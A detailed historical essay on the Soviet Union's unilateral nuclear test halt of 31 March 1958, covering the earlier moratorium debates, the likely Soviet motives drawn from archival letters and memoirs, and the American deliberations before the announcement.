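# The Soviet unilateral nuclear test halt of March 1958 and the contest for world opinion

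## Why stopping nuclear tests became a diplomatic question, 1954 to 1957

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. No country had stopped unilaterally before. The Soviet Union called on the United States and Britain, the only other countries with nuclear weapons, to do the same. The American government dismissed the announcement as propaganda, but by 22 August it had offered to suspend its own tests for one year. None of the three countries tested from early November 1958 until September 1961.

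A unilateral halt, announced before any agreement exists, can influence a rival in two ways. It may reassure the rival that the sender's intentions are peaceful. Even if it doesn't, it may put the rival under third-party pressure to stop, because allies, neutral states and voters blame whoever goes on testing. People in arms control have asked ever since whether either effect is strong enough to change what a rival does, and from 2023 the same question has come up about pauses in the development of advanced AI. The Soviet and American governments already knew the question in 1958, having spent four years weighing proposals to stop testing, partly for their effect on opinion.

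### Why tests came in series

Designers test a nuclear device to learn whether it works as they calculated and to measure its yield, the energy it releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). Laboratories usually prepared several devices at once, shipped them with instruments and crews to a remote site such as Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and fired them over some weeks or months. They then spent a long time comparing measurements with predictions and developing the next designs. During that time a country had little or nothing ready to explode, so a promise not to test barely interfered with its weapons work.

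By June 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the National Security Council, the president's senior forum on defence and foreign policy, that a moratorium on nuclear tests until January 1956 would give the United States a technical advantage, but a longer one would hurt it (National Security Council, 1954). The United States had tested that spring, and the Soviet Union would probably test that summer. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, said the date mattered because the military wanted a small megaton weapon to use against attacking bombers, and it would not be ready to test until 1956.

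Dulles also saw the flaw. If Washington proposed a halt that ended in January 1956 and asked to exempt explosions under 100 kilotons, Moscow would quickly see that the Americans had chosen the terms to suit themselves. The Council rejected the idea. The dispute of 1958 was mostly the same, with the roles reversed. A halt was easier for a country between test series than for one about to start a series, and both sides could see whom the timing favored.

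A long halt can weaken a country's ability to test. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that by 1961, after nearly three years without American tests, the Pacific sites had run down, few holes were ready for underground shots, and skills and morale in the laboratories had slipped to some extent. The United States managed nine underground explosions that year, while the Soviet Union fired about fifty devices in three months. The physicist Hans Bethe thought it very likely that specific Soviet preparations had begun by March, roughly half a year before the first shot. How much a suspension sets back a weapons program therefore depends a good deal on how hard the laboratories work during it, which a foreign government has few ways of finding out.

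### Bravo, fallout and Nehru's standstill

On 1 March 1954 (28 February by Greenwich time), the United States exploded a 15-megaton device, code-named Bravo, at Bikini. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Such explosions throw radioactive debris, called fallout, into the air. The heavier particles land nearby within hours, and the finest come down across the world over months or years. Fallout from Bravo landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of the crew, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The longer-term worry was strontium-90, a fallout product that behaves chemically like calcium and so reaches bone through milk and other food. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that testing harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised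 doubts about strontium-90 in food. Burr and Montford cite an American government study, completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Fallout gave countries with no bomb and no place in either alliance a direct grievance. On 2 April 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told parliament that Asia and its peoples always seemed to be nearest to nuclear tests (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He asked for a "standstill" on the explosions themselves, even if agreements to stop producing and stockpiling weapons had to wait. He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew of the effects, and countries outside the contest to speak up, because he thought informed world opinion was the most effective force available. United Nations records show that six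 days later India sent the statement to the Disarmament Commission, the UN body responsible for disarmament talks.

Antinuclear campaigns grew in many countries over the next few years, and Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called for a test ban. The campaigns mattered to diplomacy because they gave every government a public to appeal to.

Nehru's proposal depended on separating measures that negotiators had until then treated together. A test suspension, or moratorium, is a declared stop that a government can end when it likes, while a test ban is a binding agreement among states. Neither removes any weapons, and a country that has stopped testing can go on building bombs of designs it already trusts. Disarmament means reducing weapons and forces. Washington came to care a great deal about an intermediate measure, the cut-off, which would end the production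 of uranium and plutonium for weapons. In June 1954 Strauss stated the central American objection to a moratorium alone, calling it illusory to offer the world a halt in tests while both powers went on making bombs.

### What could be detected from abroad

Burr and Montford list four methods of detecting a foreign test. Aircraft can sample the air for fresh radioactive debris, acoustic instruments can pick up the pressure wave, electromagnetic receivers can detect the radio pulse, and seismographs can record the shaking of the ground. A large explosion in the open air leaves several of these traces, so it is hard to hide.

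Underground tests are harder to identify. The rock traps the debris and muffles the other effects, leaving the seismic signal, which can be confused with an earthquake's. If the explosion is small, a distant station may record it without providing enough information to distinguish the two. Soviet and Western scientists who studied the problem together in 1958 estimated that even a network of 160 to 170 land stations would leave between 20 and 100 events a year, of about five kilotons, that nobody could identify as natural or man-made. Settling a doubtful case would require an inspection of the site, and foreign inspectors travelling around the country looked like spies to Soviet leaders.

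Estimates in 1954 were more pessimistic. Strauss told the Council that a country could probably conceal tests of up to 50 kilotons, about three Hiroshima bombs, though the Central Intelligence Agency was a little more optimistic about catching violations. Both governments could make a reasonable case from these facts. Moscow said inspection was unnecessary because the tests people feared were visible to everyone, which was largely right for hydrogen bombs exploded in the atmosphere. Washington's objection was that only honest countries would obey a ban without inspection, a reasonable concern about small underground explosions.

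### A proposal without risk of acceptance

Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the first American suggestion of a halt before the Bravo test, proposing a moratorium on large tests to President Eisenhower on 5 February 1954. In May Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the United States could put the Russians "on the spot" by accepting a moratorium, and complained that everybody seemed to take Americans for "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

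The British were blunter. In October 1954 the diplomat Harold Caccia, on behalf of Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden, suggested that the West could propose a test moratorium to Moscow "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage", according to an internal American paper, *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956). Dulles decided against it, and in November he talked the French premier, Pierre Mendès-France, out of proposing one before the UN General Assembly.

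The idea of halting tests came up again in March 1955, when officials met to consider a new letter from Murray. He argued that the United States was far enough ahead in hydrogen weapons to stop testing the large ones. *Moratorium on Further Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Gleason, 1955) records the discussion. Gerard Smith of the State Department reported that if Murray's technical assumptions held, the psychological and propaganda advantages might be decisive. The Atomic Energy Commission's representative doubted that the lead was so large. The Defense Department wanted to test warheads for long-range missiles, and the CIA wanted to increase the lead. In May Dulles approved the conclusion that the United States should accept a halt to hydrogen bomb tests only as part of a comprehensive disarmament agreement with safeguards.

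American officials took world opinion into account, but they repeatedly gave more weight to the weapons programme and to their reluctance to treat nuclear weapons as a special case. Dulles had explained in June 1954 that any special treatment would set these weapons apart as morally bad, when American strategy relied on them.

### The Soviet offers

The Soviet Union led the push for a test ban from May 1955, when it became the first great power to propose one. In *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the American government's arms control agency, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) trace how the proposal changed.

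| Date | What Moscow proposed | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 1955 | An end to tests as an early step in a general disarmament plan | An international commission |
| 27 March 1956 | An end to hydrogen bomb tests, separate from other measures | Not needed |
| 12 July 1956 | An end to all nuclear tests | Not needed |
| 14 June 1957 | A moratorium of two or three years on all tests | Accepted, with details to follow agreement in principle |

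Over these two years, the test halt became a separate issue from the rest of disarmament, which made it easier to agree on and far easier to explain to the public. The Soviet Union also accepted inspection, then rejected it, then accepted it again. Its June 1957 offer included control posts, which were staffed monitoring stations on the territory of the nuclear powers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, said at the time that the posts were not scientifically necessary, which suggests that the offer was a concession to the Western position more than a change of mind.

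Clemens and Griffiths describe a Soviet propaganda apparatus that worked in step with the diplomats and tried to split Western elites by isolating "aggressive circles" and courting "sober" ones. But they also found that Moscow did not always seek publicity. In September 1955 the United States placed a "reservation" on all its earlier disarmament positions, in effect withdrawing them, and the Soviet press barely mentioned it, perhaps because a campaign of exposure would have driven off the moderates Moscow hoped to win. The evidence of motive is more direct for the American side, where minutes record officials explicitly discussing propaganda advantage. Clemens and Griffiths had to infer Soviet purposes from public statements and their timing.

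### The cut-off and the London talks

The most serious attempt at a bargain took place in London between March and September 1957, in a UN subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, led the American delegation and gave a progress report to the National Security Council (1957) on 23 May. Stassen believed the Soviets would accept a cut-off if a partial suspension of tests began at the same time as the inspection system, perhaps lasting from July 1958 to July 1959.

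Washington had another reason to insist on the cut-off besides Strauss's point about continued manufacture. Stassen reported that France would start making nuclear weapons within two months unless the three nuclear powers reached some agreement, and that Germany would very likely follow. The three could hardly ask others to forgo the bomb while accepting no restraint themselves. A cut-off would also have frozen stockpiles when the American one was the largest. For Moscow, it meant allowing foreign inspectors inside the Soviet atomic industry, which Stassen said caused the Soviets great apprehension. Because Washington tied the test suspension to the cut-off, a suspension that both sides could have started quickly had to wait for inspection arrangements that would take years.

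Stassen also admitted that after any suspension, world opinion would make it hard for the United States to resume testing, even if the Soviets turned out to have acted in bad faith, and that weapons scientists might leave in the meantime. He was describing the third-party pressure that Moscow would apply to the United States ten months later. A government that cares what others think may find it very hard to end a moratorium, even one it can legally end at will.

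The talks narrowed some differences and then broke down. On 14 June the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, asked the West to agree to the moratorium first and settle the inspection details later. The Western delegations refused to separate a test halt from the other disarmament measures. On 27 August Zorin spent ninety minutes attacking them, and two days later they formally proposed a package. Moscow had to accept all of it before any part, including a test halt, could take effect. The Soviet government refused to participate further in the subcommittee. Clemens and Griffiths, who draw on an earlier history by Bernhard Bechhoefer, attribute the breakdown partly to this all-or-nothing package and partly to the slowness of the Western side, which had to clear its European proposals with NATO. Stassen had also lost standing that summer, and a West German election was near.

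Both sides then took the dispute to the UN General Assembly, where ending tests under international control was a separate agenda item. On 14 November the Assembly adopted a resolution endorsing the Western approach, which combined a suspension of tests with a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons. The Soviet bloc voted against it, and the Western governments were no closer to an agreement.

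### Bulganin's letter

The Soviet Union next proposed a test halt outside the package. Its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower on 10 December 1957, two months after the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and shortly before a NATO meeting on nuclear weapons in Europe. *Letter, Nikolai Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower* (Bulganin, 1957) proposed that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain jointly announce an end to all test explosions from 1 January 1958, "at least for two or three years" to begin with. It included no cut-off and no inspection scheme for the test halt. The test proposal took up only part of one sentence, and the letter also proposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, a Germany free of them, a pact between the two alliances and a meeting of leaders.

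In his letter to Eisenhower, Bulganin argued that disarmament was stuck because the parties lacked confidence in each other, and that steps such as a test halt would create some. He also cited statesmen in India, Indonesia, Britain and France who wanted an end to the "policy of strength", and asked whether they too were Communists. Clemens and Griffiths note that similar letters went to every member of the United Nations between 10 and 14 December.

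Three weeks was too short to negotiate a treaty, but a suspension did not require one. The date also mattered because a joint halt on 1 January would have come before both the major series that the Soviet Union completed in March 1958 and the one that the United States opened in the Pacific at the end of April. Moscow announced its halt on 31 March, after the Soviet series had ended and before the American one began.

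## How Moscow decided to stop first, winter 1957 to 1958

Bulganin had proposed a joint halt from 1 January 1958, but the date passed with no agreement. Officials in the Soviet Foreign Ministry then learned that their country would stop alone. The main witness is Arkady Shevchenko, at the time a junior diplomat who followed the disarmament talks. He defected to the United States twenty years later. *Breaking with Moscow*, Time's extract from his later memoirs, describes a meeting in early February 1958 at which the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him that Khrushchev wanted a campaign against nuclear testing and had decided that "we must set an example and unilaterally discontinue the testing of nuclear weapons".

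Shevchenko asked how the ministry could explain the decision. It had recently declared that the Soviet Union could not take such a step because doing so would put it at a disadvantage against the United States. Gromyko answered rather testily that the change needed no explanation. Time quoted him as saying that the decision would have "tremendous political effect" and "That's our main objective."

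This apparent confession has limits as evidence, because Shevchenko was reconstructing a conversation from memory decades later, for Western readers, after breaking with the government he described. He also says that in 1957 he believed Moscow wanted disarmament more than Washington did, and he doesn't portray every Soviet proposal as a fraud. His department head, Semyon Tsarapkin, told him that Khrushchev was very bitter about the London talks, where the Americans had withdrawn what the Soviet side considered a significant concession.

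The larger problem is that Gromyko was passing on a decision Khrushchev had already made. He was telling subordinates how to present it, and a minister launching a campaign will naturally talk about its effect. His answer is good evidence of what the ministry was supposed to achieve, but weaker evidence of why Khrushchev chose to stop testing.

The Soviet test series ended in March, so if Shevchenko remembered the date correctly, the laboratories kept testing for several weeks after the leadership had decided to stop.

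### What historians have to work with

Western scholars in the 1960s had to infer Soviet motives mostly from public behaviour. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths pointed out in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (1965) that scholars of American policy could eventually interview the people who had made it, while those studying Soviet policy made educated guesses from circumstantial evidence. Historians have since gained access to some Soviet and Chinese records, which contradict a few of those guesses.

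Three documents from the time are especially useful because they record what Soviet leaders told an ally. Khrushchev wrote to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, four days after announcing the halt. Gromyko briefed the Chinese ambassador in October 1958, and the Soviet party leadership wrote to its Chinese counterpart in June 1959. None of the three records Khrushchev discussing the choice with his colleagues. Historians therefore have to judge each possible motive by how well it fits what Soviet leaders said in private, what else they were doing, and when.

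### World opinion

The best-supported motive is the one Gromyko gave. In the June 1959 letter, Soviet leaders told the Chinese that "the pressure of world opinion" had forced the United States and Britain into talks on ending tests, and presented this as the result of years of initiatives by the socialist countries (*Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee*, 1959, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Shevchenko's memoir and the party letter are independent of each other and were written for very different reasons, but both show Soviet leaders believing that foreign opinion could influence Western governments.

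The letter was written more than a year after the halt, when talks had already begun and its writers could claim credit for them, so it can't establish that Khrushchev expected this result in February 1958. But Bulganin's letters to every UN member in December 1957 suggest that the idea was already an old one in Moscow.

In *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*, Khrushchev (1958) asked for Chinese support, beginning with the concern of "hundreds of millions of people" about testing. He cited an appeal against tests that 9,235 academics in 44 countries had signed and sent to the UN Secretary-General that January. Beijing supported him publicly. After Eisenhower replied to Khrushchev, Peking Review (1958), an English-language weekly published in Beijing, argued that the president had not dared to refuse openly because of mounting pressure from world opinion.

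Khrushchev wrote to Zhou and Eisenhower on the same day, and his letter to Zhou largely gave the public case for the halt. It therefore reveals less than a letter to an ally might. It lists the reasons he wanted other governments to repeat, which may or may not have been the reasons that persuaded him.

### The technical balance

The ministry's earlier objection was serious, because the Americans would learn more with every shot if they kept testing after the Soviet Union stopped. A halt by both sides was more attractive. It would leave the Americans with whatever lead they had, but they would have trouble extending it and would lose their coming Pacific series.

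Khrushchev also limited what the Soviet Union would lose if the other nuclear powers ignored its halt. He told Zhou that if they went on testing, the Soviet government would no longer consider itself bound. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, describes the halt as conditional on the United States and Britain agreeing to stop testing too.

With that reservation, Moscow stood to gain from either reply. Washington would either give up a planned test series or take the blame for refusing, and if it refused, the Soviet laboratories could resume testing after a few months, having lost little. This reasoning explains why a step that looked disadvantageous to the Foreign Ministry could seem a small sacrifice to Khrushchev by the end of March. However, it is inferred from the timing and does not appear in Gromyko's reported remarks or the letter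 to Zhou.

Firmer evidence that Soviet leaders counted tests comes from the following autumn. On 27 October 1958 Gromyko told the Chinese ambassador, Liu Xiao, that Moscow still wanted a universal and permanent end to testing and firmly opposed a one-year halt. The embassy's report, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive publishes as *Cable from the Chinese Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1958), attributes the one-year idea to China, almost certainly in error for the American offer. Gromyko added that the leadership had secretly agreed to accept, as a fallback, a five-year halt if the Soviet Union could first carry out as many tests as the United States and Britain had completed since 31 March.

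Because Moscow was keeping this fallback secret, it had no propaganda value and is better evidence of Soviet interests than a speech. It suggests that Soviet leaders would accept a long halt but would not let the West keep the advantage of a summer's testing. But Gromyko had some reason to sound firm in front of an ally, and by October the Soviet government knew that its rivals had not stopped testing in the spring. His words show how much parity mattered in October, but not that Khrushchev had worked out the same terms in February.

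*Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) ranked the military balance between East and West first among the influences on Soviet arms-control policy over the whole decade. The October fallback is consistent with that ranking. But the balance cannot fully explain the halt, because in 1957 Moscow had thought that stopping tests unilaterally would hurt it militarily.

### Fallout and the fear of war

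In his letter to Zhou, Khrushchev wrote that every test added radioactive dust and harmed the health of people everywhere, including future generations. He said the Soviet government had therefore concluded that the question could not be put off any longer. But in the preceding weeks it had finished a large series of tests, which a government acting mainly to protect health would not have done first.

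Some Soviet weapons scientists worried about fallout. Viktor Adamskii, a theoretical physicist at Arzamas-16, a leading weapons laboratory, when the test-ban talks began in October 1958, later described in *Dear Mr. Krushchev* how he and his colleagues worried about the consequences of testing and tried to influence policy. The best-known appeal by Soviet weapons scientists, from Andrei Sakharov and Igor Kurchatov, came later in 1958 and was about whether to resume tests, so it can't explain the decision to stop.

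The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that scientists mattered in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The book draws on Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet policy from Khrushchev to the early Yeltsin years, and includes a chapter on Khrushchev's test ban. Evangelista concludes that international networks of scientists and activists were sometimes crucial in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. One of these networks was Pugwash, which began in 1957 as a series of meetings between scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In a review of the book, Herbert Abrams (2001) notes that American and Soviet institutions tended to dismiss such people as amateurs, so their ideas got a hearing only when the scientists had enough standing.

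Arguments about fallout could plausibly have reached Khrushchev this way. Evangelista concludes generally that such networks had influence "at times" over several decades. Applying this to February 1958 would also require knowing which argument reached Khrushchev that winter and whether it changed his mind. The petition he quoted to Zhou shows that he knew what foreign scientists were saying. He could have valued the petition as a warning, as useful publicity, or as both.

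Khrushchev's fear of nuclear war is better documented than any fear of fallout. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, use Soviet archives to show how this fear developed. In April 1954 he received an article by Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, and other scientists. They wrote that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the countries at war. Khrushchev was surprised and telephoned Kurchatov, who told him the article understated the danger.

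In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb. The test report described nearly complete destruction within five kilometres and visible effects 300 to 400 kilometres away, although the designers had cut the yield by at least 500 kilotons for fear of excessive damage. By that winter, members of the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, were discussing nuclear war as a threat to the survival of both the Soviet Union and the capitalist countries. In January 1956 Kliment Voroshilov, the formal head of state, told his colleagues that everyone would die within a few generations, and Khrushchev did not contradict him.

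This fear gave Khrushchev a real reason to want some restraint on the arms race, though he did not give up nuclear threats, as Craig and Radchenko also show. The fear does not explain the timing, because he had held these views for two years before the Soviet Union stopped testing.

### Saving money

The Soviet government was cutting its conventional forces in the same months. On 6 January 1958 it announced a reduction of 300,000 men, which American diplomats analysed three days later in a telegram printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Vol. X, Part 1, FRUS, 1958-60*. On 25 March, six days before the test halt, the Council of Ministers decided to scrap 250 naval vessels, including cruisers and destroyers, according to *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024).

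Khrushchev cut the navy because he believed missiles had made large surface ships obsolete, though the three decisions together look like a programme of economy. He was relying more on nuclear weapons and less on everything else, which gave him good reason to protect the testing of warheads. The cuts are therefore weak evidence that he stopped the tests to save money. Khrushchev did not mention cost to Zhou, and Shevchenko did not recall Gromyko mentioning it. Clemens judged that economic pressures both encouraged and limited Soviet arms control but generally mattered less than events abroad.

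The troop cut may be more relevant as a precedent, because Moscow had already announced it that winter without waiting for the West to agree.

### China and West Germany

If the existing nuclear powers stopped testing, a newcomer would find it harder to justify a first explosion. Khrushchev used this argument with Zhou, whose government was trying to acquire nuclear weapons with Soviet help. He wrote that an agreement was still relatively easy to reach because only three countries had nuclear weapons, but that others might acquire them in time and make it more complicated.

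Western analysts long suspected that Moscow wanted a test ban partly to restrain China. Clemens argued in 1965 that relations with Beijing had become a key influence on Soviet foreign policy by the second half of 1957 at the latest, and that they were deteriorating almost continuously. He thought the Chinese threat pushed Moscow towards the West more strongly than loyalty to its ally held it back. A Time cover story on the later Geneva negotiations reported that Russian delegates hinted privately that they did not want China to have nuclear bombs.

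The archives show that Moscow and Beijing were on friendlier terms in the winter of the decision. The historians Shen and Xia (2012) write that on 15 October 1957 the two governments signed an agreement under which Moscow would supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and help in designing a test site. They believe Khrushchev personally decided to help, to repay the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, for supporting him against his rivals that summer. Pantsov and Pivovarov write that in January 1958 the Soviet side handed over two R-2 ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads.

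Clemens relied on accusations that Beijing published in 1963. He doubted that the 1957 agreement had necessarily promised a sample bomb, and thought a change in Chinese military doctrine in mid-1958 showed that Moscow had refused some of China's requests. Shen and Xia, using Chinese and Russian records, found that Moscow had promised the bomb and was still cooperating in the first half of 1958. The serious quarrels came in the second half, over a joint radio station, a proposed joint submarine fleet and China's shelling of the island of Jinmen. Khrushchev therefore probably did not stop testing in March mainly to deny China the bomb, since he had promised five months earlier to help build one and his specialists were carrying out the promise.

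Khrushchev may still have wanted China to remain far behind. Soviet specialists could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and their leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced one. In his memoirs, Khrushchev claimed to have given the Chinese almost everything they asked for and to have kept no secrets from them, which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on the memoirs for his motives elsewhere.

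Shen and Xia also describe a dilemma that predated the halt. Moscow wanted Chinese support for its disarmament proposals and would have to give China nuclear assistance in return, but a Chinese weapons programme would undermine those proposals. They say this is why Moscow declined in 1956 to help build up China's missile programme.

The conflict became acute in June 1959, when the Soviet party leaders wrote to Beijing that they would withhold the sample bomb. They explained that the test-ban talks might collapse if the West found out about it, and that if the talks succeeded, a Chinese test would give Western governments grounds to abandon the treaty. Shen and Xia trace the decision to the quarrels of the previous year, so the talks may have been partly an excuse. But by then Soviet leaders clearly understood that a test ban and a Chinese bomb were hard to reconcile. There is much less reason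 to think that preventing a Chinese bomb was their purpose in February 1958.

The evidence about West Germany is thinner. Bulganin's December letter had called for a Germany free of nuclear weapons, so the concern was real and recent. But a test halt could have hindered only a bomb that the Germans developed themselves, and would not have stopped the United States from stationing its own warheads there. Khrushchev did not name Germany in his letter to Zhou, where he would have had no diplomatic reason to avoid the subject. The evidence includes no document that connects the German question to the decision to stop testing.

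### Khrushchev's position at home

On 27 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the country's formal legislature, made Khrushchev premier in place of Bulganin, while he remained party leader. Four days later the Supreme Soviet approved the test halt, so the halt can look like Khrushchev's first gesture as premier.

Shevchenko's date is evidence against this. If Gromyko was giving instructions in early February, Khrushchev had decided about seven weeks before he became premier. The session of the Supreme Soviet was a convenient occasion to announce the halt, since the test series was finished and the country's attention was on its new premier.

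Khrushchev's victory over his rivals in June 1957 may have mattered more. In 1954 Georgii Malenkov, then premier, had said publicly that nuclear war could destroy world civilisation. Khrushchev used the remark against him, and when the party leadership removed Malenkov the next year, Vyacheslav Molotov ridiculed it before the Central Committee. Craig and Radchenko conclude that Khrushchev knew from this episode how dangerous it was to appear soft on nuclear war. By 1958 Malenkov and Molotov had both lost their places in the leadership after trying to overthrow Khrushchev, so he could stop testing with less fear that a colleague would accuse him of weakness.

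Khrushchev still had critics. Shevchenko recalls that Stalin's old followers often grumbled about Khrushchev, and that Shevchenko's own superior, Kirill Novikov, spoke fondly of the "real order" of Stalin's day. Khrushchev may have needed a success abroad to silence such people, or he may have acted because they were no longer strong enough to stop him. Bloomfield and colleagues noted in 1965 that a bold disarmament proposal could come from a united leadership or be a way to defeat opponents within a divided one. A motive that fits both situations explains very little without some record of what Khrushchev's colleagues said. Clemens thought that domestic politics, like the economy, was secondary.

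### Propaganda and a real wish for a ban

American officials tended to assume that the Soviet halt was either propaganda or sincere, but not both. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, questioned its significance because Moscow had announced it just after an unusually intense series of tests. His suspicion was reasonable, but the timing is consistent with either motive, since a government that sincerely wants a mutual ban will also prefer to complete its own series first.

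Soviet leaders had a practical reason to combine the two aims. They had proposed a test halt for three years and failed to get one by negotiation. A campaign for "political effect" could also win a ban that served Soviet interests, if the publicity forced Washington to accept one. In 1959 the party leaders wrote to the Chinese that world opinion had pushed the West into talks, and that a treaty would be a great victory for both the socialist camp and "the cause of peace".

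People in Moscow did not all need to have the same purpose. Gromyko could regard the halt chiefly as a campaign while physicists at Arzamas-16 hoped it would reduce fallout, and Khrushchev could want a ban without having decided how much inspection he would accept in return. Bloomfield and colleagues considered whether Moscow used conciliatory disarmament proposals purely to relax tensions and never intended to accept serious controls, but they did not think the evidence available in 1965 could settle the question.

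Later Soviet conduct partly answers the question. By June 1959 the Soviet leaders had agreed to a British compromise that would allow a fixed number of inspections in each country every year, and they told the Chinese that they were doing all they could to obtain a treaty. They had a motive to exaggerate, since they were using the treaty to justify withholding a bomb they had promised the Chinese. But accepting inspectors was a real concession that would have been odd to offer for publicity alone, and it shows that Moscow was seriously interested in a ban by 1959. In February 1958 Khrushchev did not yet have to decide how much he would give up for a ban, because he was giving up very little by stopping after a completed test series.

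## How Washington foresaw the announcement and failed to act first, January to March 1958

On 6 January 1958, about a month before Gromyko told Shevchenko that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop testing, the National Security Council debated Harold Stassen's plan to suspend tests for two years. Stassen, still Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, wanted to break up the all-or-nothing package the West had offered in London the previous August.

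### Stassen's plan and Lodge's warning

Stassen set out the plan in a paper that James Lay, the Council's executive secretary, circulated beforehand as *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1957). The United States and the Soviet Union would each accept eight to twelve monitoring stations, and inspectors from the stations could go promptly to any spot where the instruments indicated a probable explosion. Testing would stop for 24 months from 1 September 1958, or whenever the agreement took effect, and a violation by one side would release the other early. Stassen did not think the Senate could approve a treaty before September, by which time the United States would have finished Hardtack, the large series of Pacific tests due to begin at the end of April.

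His political case rested on a vote at the United Nations the previous November. India had proposed a test suspension with inspections, and the United States had defeated it by 34 votes to 24, with 20 abstentions. But no African country had voted with Washington, and only four Asian countries had: Nationalist China, the Philippines, Pakistan and Israel. Stassen thought Asia and Africa would probably tip the balance between the Soviet bloc and the West. He also quoted the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, who believed that the Soviets genuinely wanted a first agreement and that their rejection of the August package did not prove otherwise.

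Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, came down from New York for the meeting. He and Stassen worried that slow American reactions on disarmament were isolating the country morally, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. After the meeting, Stassen explained in *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Disarmament (Stassen) to President Eisenhower* how the offer could work even if Moscow rejected it. The Soviets had accepted inspection posts in principle the previous June. If they now refused the posts, Washington could bring third-party pressure against Moscow by continuing to press a point that ordinary people would understand.

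The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed him. In written comments sent to the Council in another *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, they argued that Moscow would pick the parts of the package it liked, such as a test suspension, and ignore the rest. They also argued that stopping tests would not in itself control any weapons.

Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission was less alarmed about the weapons programme than his later opposition might suggest. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) record his view that the United States could still stockpile warheads for its long-range and intermediate-range missiles, and that the laboratories would lose momentum but suffer no serious setback if testing resumed after two years. But he expected severe damage to work on small "clean" weapons, which produce less fallout, and on peaceful uses of hydrogen explosions. He added that the physicists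 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted several score stations in the Soviet Union rather than a dozen. His main objection was that the plan was a retreat from a sound position.

Dulles took the same position. He said he might support Stassen if only technical and military considerations mattered, but that a concession now would let Soviet propagandists claim either that the Americans were frightened or that Moscow had been right. He predicted that Britain would not support a suspension until Congress changed the law that kept American weapons information from the British.

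Vice President Richard Nixon then asked why the Soviets were pushing so hard for a halt if it would leave the United States ahead, and nobody could settle the question. Dulles supposed that the Soviets had all the weapons they needed to attack the United States. Strauss thought they expected to cheat while the Americans kept their word, and Stassen thought they feared the spread of the bomb to other countries.

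Eisenhower agreed with Stassen and Lodge that world opinion mattered and was growing more insistent. But he thought NATO might break up if the United States agreed with Moscow to stop testing before Congress had changed the law. He kept the August package "for the time being" and ordered a technical study of what each side would lose by stopping and whether anyone could monitor a halt. Stassen resigned that winter.

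### The clean bomb as an alternative

Some officials hoped to win back opinion without giving up any tests. In *Memorandum to the President*, dated 14 February, Dearborn (1958) wrote that people abroad thought an end to testing was overdue and saw the United States as resisting it. He suggested that Eisenhower promise to make and use only clean weapons once testing had produced them. Until then, the country would test underground or fire only clean devices above ground, and it would offer to share the principles of clean weapons with Moscow. If the Soviets objected, they would appear to be the ones exposing mankind to fallout.

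Captain John Morse of the commission's staff set out the weaknesses of the idea in a paper attached to the memorandum. The American stockpile contained no clean weapons, and the military showed little real interest in them. Praising clean bombs also implied that existing ones were dangerously radioactive. Morse expected the United States to find itself "cornered on the narrow issue" of a test suspension, where it would dislike either choice.

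### The warning from Moscow

Khrushchev had been hinting for several weeks that he might halt nuclear tests unilaterally, and American reporters had noticed. By the third week of March, the American embassy in Moscow had reported that an announcement might come soon.

The embassy's warning reached Dulles in a footnote to a policy review from Philip Farley, who had taken over disarmament work at the State Department. The review was dated 18 March and revised on 21 March. In *Memorandum From the Secretary of State's Special Assistant for Disarmament*, Farley proposed suspending tests for three years from 1 January 1959, or from whenever the two sides agreed on control posts. Testing would resume after three years if they had not also agreed on an inspected cut-off. In the footnote, Farley cited the embassy's telegram and called the matter urgent. He warned that a unilateral Soviet halt would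 be a major propaganda victory and would deprive the United States of the main benefits it expected from a negotiated halt, which were inspection and an obstacle to new nuclear powers.

Farley's timetable was too slow for the danger he had warned of. He recommended taking the proposals to a panel of outside advisers, then to the National Security Council, and in April to the British, French and Canadians. Even if everyone had agreed, the United States would have had nothing to announce for weeks.

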